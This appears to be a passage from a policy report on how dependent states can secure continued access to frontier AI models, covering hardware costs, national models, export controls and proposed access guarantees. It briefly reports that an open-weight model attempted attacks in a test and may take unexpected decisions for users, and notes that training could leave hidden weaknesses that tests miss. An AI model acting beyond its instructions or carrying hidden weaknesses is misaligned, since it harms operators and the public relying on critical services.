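Open-weight models also leave more of the safety work to the operator. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the test. Its developer, Moonshot AI, warns that the model may make unexpected decisions for the user when instructions are unclear, and recommends setting explicit limits. An engineer can catch such a decision by an assistant that only explains alarms, but for an agent that opens repair orders, the grid company would have to build and test the limits itself.

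### The machines it needs

If each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters takes up 4 bits, or half a byte, the weights alone need 1.4 terabytes of memory. An AI accelerator, the kind of chip that runs such models, often has 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least 18 of them:

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes; 1,400 ÷ 80 = 17.5

At 8 bits per parameter, it would need 35 gigabytes. Storing the weights in fewer bits rounds them, which can slightly change the model's answers, so an operator should test the exact compressed version it plans to use.

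Eighteen accelerators would hold the model but leave very little memory for conversations in progress, which need more when they involve long documents. Moonshot recommends groups of 64 or more. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 costs $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 per accelerator. At that rate, 64 would cost roughly $2 million to $3 million, and a second site for emergencies would double that. Small orders may cost more per chip, and these figures exclude engineers' pay.

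The grid company would also have to power and cool the accelerators. The same large cluster needs 130 to 180 megawatts, so 64 accelerators would draw about 80 to 115 kilowatts. Cruzes writes that air cooling stops being practical at around 20 to 30 kilowatts per rack, the cabinet that holds the machines. The company could spread the accelerators over about five racks or install liquid cooling. This is manageable for a company that runs a high-voltage network, but a small water company would have to share a national or regional facility, or use a much smaller model that fits on one machine.

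Renting such machines from a cloud company is cheaper, but it gives control back to the host. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend storing the weights locally and having enough local computing capacity to run them. They point out that a government can close a distribution channel as easily as it can cut off access to a hosted model.

### Who publishes the next version?

An open-weight model stays available, but developers may stop publishing newer ones. Chinese companies now lead in publishing open-weight models, and Beijing could restrict later generations, perhaps after somebody uses a Chinese model against Chinese interests. A company can also keep its next model closed for commercial reasons.

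The United States may become a second obstacle. In July 2026 the US government was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models. The Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and companies, asked the administration to base safeguards on what a model can do and how it is used, rather than on whether it is published. Two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Mistral and others argued in a joint statement that defenders need models comparable to those of their attackers. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign the statement as first published, and they were making the opposite case about Chinese models in Washington that week. Everyone involved had a commercial interest. Start-ups get cheap open-weight models, Nvidia sells the chips to run them, and the developers of closed models compete with them.

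The founders' letter distinguishes a service that a company in a hostile country runs remotely from published weights that a local company runs itself. This distinction would help a state decide which Chinese models to allow. A local copy of Kimi K3 on a disconnected machine sends nothing to China, and Beijing can't switch it off. Its training could still have left biases or hidden weaknesses that tests don't find, which is a risk with American models too. Operators should therefore be more careful about what they allow such a copy to do than about where its data goes.

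If no new open models appeared, a state with good engineers could still train an existing one further on its own language and documents. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that this costs single-digit millions of dollars per model. The extra training can help the alarm assistant better understand local names and procedures, but it won't make a 2026 model competitive with the best models of 2029.

### Training a national model

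Of these remedies, only a national model would give a state a say in how the model behaves from the start. A foreign model carries its developer's training choices wherever it runs, as the Pentagon's judges noted about Claude. The state would also have jurisdiction over a national model's engineers, so it could much more easily enforce orders to repair the model or continue the service.

Keeping up is expensive. If the trend Woodward and Rogoyski cite continues, the hardware and energy for one final training run will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. The developer must also pay for researchers, failed experiments and data centres. A one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly $40 billion, and its chips lose value quickly as better ones appear.

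Europe successfully built its own satellite navigation network, Galileo, because the United States could deny others the use of GPS. But navigation satellites remain accurate for years, while a model that was at the frontier two years ago may now be mediocre. A state that trained one frontier model would have to pay for another almost at once.

Matching an older model gets cheaper over time, because the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months. After two years, it takes an eighth as much. A country that can't afford to train a frontier model today could probably afford to match it later, but by then it could probably download a foreign model of similar ability for free. The remaining reasons to train its own would be language, trust in how the model was made, and protection in case nobody publishes good weights in the future.

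Existing programmes suggest that national models are unlikely to reach the frontier. The fifty top-ranked general models all come from the United States and China, which also hold most of the computing power. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, in which about 70% of national AI projects had a foreign partner, mostly American. Japan and the United Arab Emirates accounted for over two-thirds of the disclosed funding.

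The United Arab Emirates has put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024 and produced a family of open-weight models called Falcon. It still relies on American chips, and accepted limits on working with China to get them. The European Union hopes to raise €200 billion and build four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 processors each. Even five would have fewer processors in total than Colossus 2, a single American site with some 550,000. The Commission's proposed act lists frontier models as one of eight research challenges, but closing that gap would take far more than a research programme.

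Britain's main public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, and a single frontier training cluster needs about 25 to 35 times that. British firms have been using Isambard-AI to build a national open-weight model, planned for late 2026. Such a model could work well for British public services even if it is far less capable than frontier models. India has taken a similar route with the company Sarvam, which trained a model on Indian languages for uses such as health and education.

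Pooling computing resources lowers the cost for each state but does not speed up access. Ten small states can share a supercomputer that none of them could afford alone, and the EU already shares supercomputers for science. The states would have to agree in advance who gets to use it in an emergency, when all ten would want it at once.

### Several layers

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that states should combine the cheaper remedies and not compete to build frontier models. They recommend that organisations use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer states, and keep an open-weight model as a fallback. The state would pay for local machines to run such models for government and critical infrastructure, and for people who can test the models. It would also negotiate guarantees of access with the producer states, pool capacity with its neighbours, train specialists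 and keep fixing ordinary security weaknesses.

One paper, published without peer review, estimates tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for the local machines, and tens of millions a year for testing and training staff. These figures are rough orders of magnitude, but a medium-sized country could afford even three times as much. It could not afford to train a frontier model.

The advice to use models from two producer states is hard to follow because it means having one American supplier and one Chinese one, and many governments wouldn't let a Chinese company host a model for their power grid. Australian operators blocked DeepSeek on their government's advice. In practice, the Chinese model would be an open-weight one run on local machines, so for most of these states the same model would be both the second source and the fallback. That would still protect an operator against an American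 order, but not against a fault in that model when it is needed.

One of three objections that Woodward and Rogoyski answer is that export controls on models will fail anyway, as American controls on encryption did in the 1990s, because good open models spread freely. They reply that controls can do real harm before they fail, since a country locked out for a year during rapid progress misses that year's advances. This is convincing for cyber defence but much less so for summarising patient records, where an older model will do.

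AI progress might also level off, which would keep an old copy of a model useful for longer. That would be welcome, but it is risky for states to plan on it, since earlier predictions of a plateau have tended to come too soon. Local machines for running open models are useful whether or not progress slows, while a national frontier programme is worthwhile only under rather special conditions.

The last objection is that June 2026 was an aberration, because the government soon restored access and the loss of customers put pressure on it. One reply is that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown it works. That seems plausible, though one case is little evidence either way.

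### What Ukraine plans

Ukraine was planning something close to this layered approach before the June suspension. In March 2026, the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Канал asked Danylo Tsvok, chief AI officer at the digital ministry, what the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic meant for Ukraine. He said the ministry wanted critical systems, including defence, to work independently under any conditions. It was creating a national language model and its own computing centre, the AI Factory.

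Until then, and probably afterwards, Ukraine will also use foreign models. Tsvok described a "hybrid approach", in which the state runs foreign technology on servers it controls and designs its services so that it can quickly switch models. Diia.AI, the assistant in the government's public services app, uses Google's open-weight model Gemma. The model receives only anonymised information, and the ministry's own teams attack the ministry's products to find weaknesses.

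By the five abilities, this is a strong plan for ordinary public services. The state can monitor the model on its servers, stop it, keep it running, stay on a tested version and switch to another model. Tsvok gives no figures for how long a switch takes, and some of what he describes is still planned. He also acknowledged the main constraint, that wartime budgets go to defence first. The ministry therefore seeks money and expertise from Ukrainian and international partners, some of which could be the foreign companies it is trying not to depend on.

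Ukraine also shows the limits of hosting everything domestically. In 2022 it moved large amounts of government data to foreign clouds, including Amazon's, because Russian missiles could destroy servers in Kyiv. Russia may still be able to hit a domestic data centre that the US government can't switch off, and the centre needs steady electricity from a grid that Russia keeps attacking. For Ukraine, a second copy of the model's weights and some rented machines in a friendly country may be more useful than a larger centre at home. That country's government could interrupt access to the copy, but this would be unlikely to happen at the same time as a missile strike on the centre in Ukraine.

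## Can a state obtain a reliable promise of continued access?

As of December 2026, no dependent state appears to have a binding promise that its hospitals or power companies can keep using American frontier models. The United Arab Emirates has the firmest published assurance from Washington, but it covers chips rather than models. A developer can't guarantee access because its own government can override the guarantee, and a new president may not keep a predecessor's promise. A more reliable promise is possible, though it would probably have to leave the United States some way to stop a dangerous model.

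### Whose promise counts

If the US government forbids a service that a developer has guaranteed to the grid company, the developer will almost certainly obey the government and break the contract. The developer can promise to give longer notice before it retires a model, or to challenge in court any order it thinks unlawful, but only the government can promise not to give the order.

How long a government's promise lasts depends partly on its form. A US president can cancel an executive order or a political agreement without Congress. In 2015 President Obama agreed with Iran and five other powers to lift sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. President Trump restored the sanctions in 2018, which led Telekom Deutschland to cut off an Iranian bank. A statute is harder to undo because Congress has to pass another to repeal it, but no Congress can stop a later Congress from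 doing so. Treaties aren't permanent either. In 2002 President George W. Bush took the United States out of its treaty with Russia on missile defences without a vote in Congress.

Policy can also change within one administration. On 2 June 2026 a White House executive order set up a voluntary review of new models and expressly created no licensing requirement. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic gave the government a preview of its model and worked with officials to reduce the risks. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence. This didn't strictly conflict with the order, because the department relied on older export law. But a customer could easily have taken the order as a sign that American models would stay on sale, so a useful promise of access has to name the powers it limits.

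According to Chavez, the underlying problem is that the laws behind sanctions and export controls last until Congress repeals them, while any administration can drop a policy of using them sparingly.

### Chavez's rules for a cut-off

Chavez would let the United States keep its power to cut off allies, but proposes rules for when and how it may do so. The rules would protect only allies and trusted partners that keep security commitments of their own, and only systems whose failure would affect the public, such as health care and critical infrastructure.

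The government could cut off such a partner only for specific reasons. Chavez lists evading sanctions, diverting technology to banned users, prohibited military or intelligence use, a serious security breach, stealing model weights, and similar acts. The government would normally have to warn the partner first and give it time to fix the problem. It would also have to name the law it was using, so that nobody could pass off a government order as the provider's own decision.

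Lesser measures, such as slowing the service or supervising its handover to someone else, would come before a full cut-off. Even after a cut-off, AI systems that support essential public services would keep running. Narrowly defined emergencies would have a faster procedure. To restrict a whole model rather than a particular customer, the government would have to justify the breadth of the order and choose the narrowest version that met the concern.

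Under these rules, the government would have had to rely on the emergency procedure and the rule about whole models for the June 2026 suspension, because no ally had done anything wrong. It would have had to explain why it was cutting off every foreigner, and the grid company would probably have had a claim to keep its assistant running. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect citizenship data. This could make a narrower order easier to carry out, including one that spared only Americans.

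Chavez would start with the American AI Exports Program, through which Washington gives selected export deals diplomatic and financial support. Each deal would bind the government to the limits on cut-offs and require the companies to provide continuity plans, access logs, encryption keys held by the customer, and ways to leave. The companies already sell most of these features, but could no longer withdraw them at will. A few European projects could serve as a pilot, and Congress would eventually write the terms into law.

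Chavez used to run public policy teams at Google and Microsoft, and his plan would help American companies keep European customers, though it could help those customers too. However, the plan would not protect the grid company during the pilot, because the company bought its assistant through an ordinary commercial account. Chavez wants cut-offs to be open to challenge but doesn't say who could sue the government over one. A hospital in Lyon might not be able to, and the developer might prefer to negotiate, as Anthropic did in June.

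As a partial answer, Rasser proposes that Congress create an independent agency to review dangerous models and a new emergency power that courts could supervise. The agency would check a reported danger within 72 hours and could then impose a temporary measure, ranging from a software repair to restricted access. Someone independent would have to confirm the finding, and the measure would lapse unless the agency justified it in writing within 30 days. The United States and its allies would eventually recognise each other's reviews.

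The June suspension lasted no more than 30 days, so Rasser's time limit would not have shortened it. His agency might well have chosen a milder measure, but the limit alone would protect operators mainly from longer suspensions. They would still need a fallback for the first month.

### What allies have been given since June

At the G7 summit in Évian, three days after the suspension began, several delegations raised the idea of giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. Diplomats quoted in The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* said the delegations spoke mainly to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, on the sidelines of a dinner. The partners could have been countries or companies, and the main purpose was better cyber defence. Anthropic had already given Mythos to organisations in more than 15 countries, including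 some in the power and water sectors.

The leaders were still discussing the scheme when the summit ended on 17 June. According to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, the leaders used their joint statement to direct officials to study how frontier models might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. President Macron expected progress on access within weeks. The G7 seems not to have announced an agreed scheme by December.

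Washington decided individual cases instead, starting with the exemption for American organisations on 26 June. In July, CNBC reported that the White House had begun dictating which companies could use the newest models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided. A White House official denied that it approved releases, according to a repost of the report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The administration also has a "trusted partner" programme for companies that want models before their public release. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership as highly sought after in corporate America. Early access for a company doesn't guarantee a country that its services will continue.

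Britain's experience shows how quickly such decisions can change. In September the White House asked for new models to be kept from Britain's AI Security Institute, and in October it dropped the request. NDTV Profit reports that the British minister Kanishka Narayan had lobbied for the change and credited it to a recent summit with King Charles III. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) says American developers are now permitted to share their models. They aren't obliged to, and the permission concerns safety tests, not access to the models that British hospitals use.

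The broadest agreement so far, the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026, contains no promise of continued access. The United States signed it with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. All belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains. In the text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signatories recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" and propose five working groups, including one on security and resilience. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, relays criticism that the wider initiative is non-binding and leaves out close partners such as Canada.

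| Arrangement | What the partner gets | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| G7 trusted-partner channel | No agreed scheme announced | Washington continues to decide case by case |
| British testing access | Developers may share new models before release | Washington can object again, or a developer can decline |
| Emirati chip assurance | Continued purchases of American chips | Washington may decide that the security terms are no longer met |
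| San Francisco Declaration | Shared principles and proposed working groups | A cut-off would break no specific promise in it |

The Emirati assurance is more concrete than the others. In 2025 the US and the UAE agreed on a partnership with joint oversight of security. After the partnership's working group first met in March 2026, the State Department described the terms on chips as "ironclad", according to The National's *US-UAE AI working group's first meeting 'deepens alignment'*. The first chips had arrived by May.

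Chavez points out that the promise isn't a law or a general pledge against cut-offs. But Washington has repeated it in public, so breaking it without a good reason would make other buyers trust Washington less. The promise is also easier to keep than one about hosted models, because chips that have reached Abu Dhabi normally keep working if deliveries stop, whereas using a hosted model requires continued permission. The June order on Fable 5 applied to Emiratis as it did to all other foreigners, regardless of how firm their agreement on chips was.

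### Removing the switch: GPS and Galileo

The United States once went beyond promising restraint and removed a capability that other countries feared. Anyone can receive GPS signals, but until 2000 the US government deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. President Clinton ended this practice, known as Selective Availability, and in 2007 the government committed to building future GPS satellites without the capability.

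The second step was much harder to reverse. A new president in 2001 could have ordered the degradation to resume, but restoring it once satellites were built without it would have meant designing and launching new ones. Clinton said in 2000 that, even without the degradation, the United States could deny the signal in a particular region if its security was threatened.

Europe built its own system, Galileo, anyway. European governments had approved its development in 2002 and launched a test satellite in 2005, so the stronger American commitment came too late to change much. Europe also wanted a satellite navigation industry and a system under civilian control, so an earlier commitment might not have stopped Galileo. Chavez concludes that Washington should make its offer on AI now, while the EU is still writing its rules and most of the big investments are only planned.

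The GPS solution doesn't transfer easily to hosted AI. A satellite broadcasts the same signal to everybody, so engineers can leave out the part that degrades it without breaking the satellite. Whoever runs a hosted model can refuse any single request. The nearest equivalent of the 2007 decision would be to give the partner a copy of the weights that works without the developer. The AI Kill Switch Act now before Congress would instead require developers to keep the ability to shut down hosted models.

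### What can dependent states offer or withhold?

Allies have won limits on American power when they controlled something Washington needed, but Europe has no such leverage over an AI model that runs in Virginia. In 2006 The New York Times revealed that the US Treasury was collecting European payment data from SWIFT, the bank messaging network. SWIFT later moved its storage of messages between European banks out of the United States, so the Treasury needed Europe's agreement to keep receiving them. The European Parliament rejected the first agreement in 2010 and five months later accepted a revised one that included European oversight of the requests.

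The EU does have a large market to bargain with. Macron argued in June that nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", as reported in Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). Under the proposed cloud law, the EU could make a more specific offer by letting American companies into the stricter levels of its public market in return for binding limits on cut-offs. There is no evidence that the market argument brought Fable 5 back, and Anthropic's new filter is a more obvious reason.

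A state's threat to boycott developers is also weak while the alternatives are poor. A European boycott now would hurt European hospitals sooner than American developers. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reports that the Commission estimates technological sovereignty needs at least €500 billion of investment. European leaders plan to discuss AI again in February 2027.

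Dutch control over chipmaking equipment is more useful in slow negotiations over rules than as a response to a developer suddenly withdrawing its model. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But existing machines would keep producing for some time, so an export ban would take months to hurt a developer that can withdraw its model in an evening. ASML also relies on American components, which gives the US government a way to retaliate. Rasser wants the Netherlands and Taiwan in the international network that would recognise model reviews, partly because of their importance to the semiconductor industry.

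China has already used an export ban in this kind of dispute. In December 2024, it stopped exports of gallium and germanium to the United States in retaliation for American chip restrictions, as Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* recounts. But China can risk such a dispute because it is a producer state with its own models, and Denmark is not in that position.

The United Arab Emirates is the clearest recent case of a dependent state bargaining for AI technology. It has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States and is hosting a campus planned to draw 5 gigawatts, far more than any AI data centre now running. It also fought beside the United States against Iran, carrying out dozens of airstrikes. The Trump administration then moved the country into a more favourable export category. The change lets its main AI company, G42, buy chips freely for at least nine months, according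 to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. An American official said the Emirates had proved to be a reliable ally in the war.

Other motives may have mattered too. The Emirati national security adviser, who controls G42, was among the investors who agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of a Trump family cryptocurrency company. Democrats call this a major conflict of interest, and the White House denies any conflict. Few states could copy the bargain. The bargain also seems to deepen the UAE's dependence, since G42 reportedly plans to become a mostly American-owned company. The Emirati ambassador said in May, "We are not hedging", according to Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026). If the UAE has given up its alternatives, it will have less to bargain with next time.

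A host country could offer land and electricity for a large data centre on the condition that the developer keep a copy of one model there for local hospitals, with local staff able to run it. The copy would be more useful in a dispute than another written assurance, though the US government would probably have to approve it.

### Why Washington won't promise unconditionally

An unconditional promise would leave the United States unable to act if a model it had promised to allies turned out to help attackers disable power grids. It would also protect the access of a partner that passed restricted chips or model weights to a hostile state. American officials say they were reluctant to act even in June. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites one who told Politico that the government turned to export controls as "a last resort" after hours of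 pleading with Anthropic had failed. Anthropic disputes how serious the danger was, but a future danger may be serious.

This is a good argument against an unconditional promise, but neither Chavez nor Rasser asks for one. A conditional promise still requires someone to decide whether its conditions have been met. If Washington alone judges what counts as an emergency, a partner has little more protection than it had on 12 June. If an ally could veto the decision, the United States might have to leave a dangerous model running while the two governments argued. Review by an American court or an independent agency is a plausible compromise, although dependent states would still rely on another country's institutions.

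They could also ask for a more modest promise of equal treatment. Washington could still withdraw a dangerous model from everyone, but if it let American hospitals keep using the model, it would have to let hospitals in partner countries keep using it too. A partner that diverted technology would lose this protection. Export law is badly suited to such a promise because it treats foreigners differently from Americans, so Congress would first have to create a power to withdraw a model at home, as Rasser proposes. Breaches would at least be easy to spot, because American hospitals would still be using a model that the partner's hospitals had lost.
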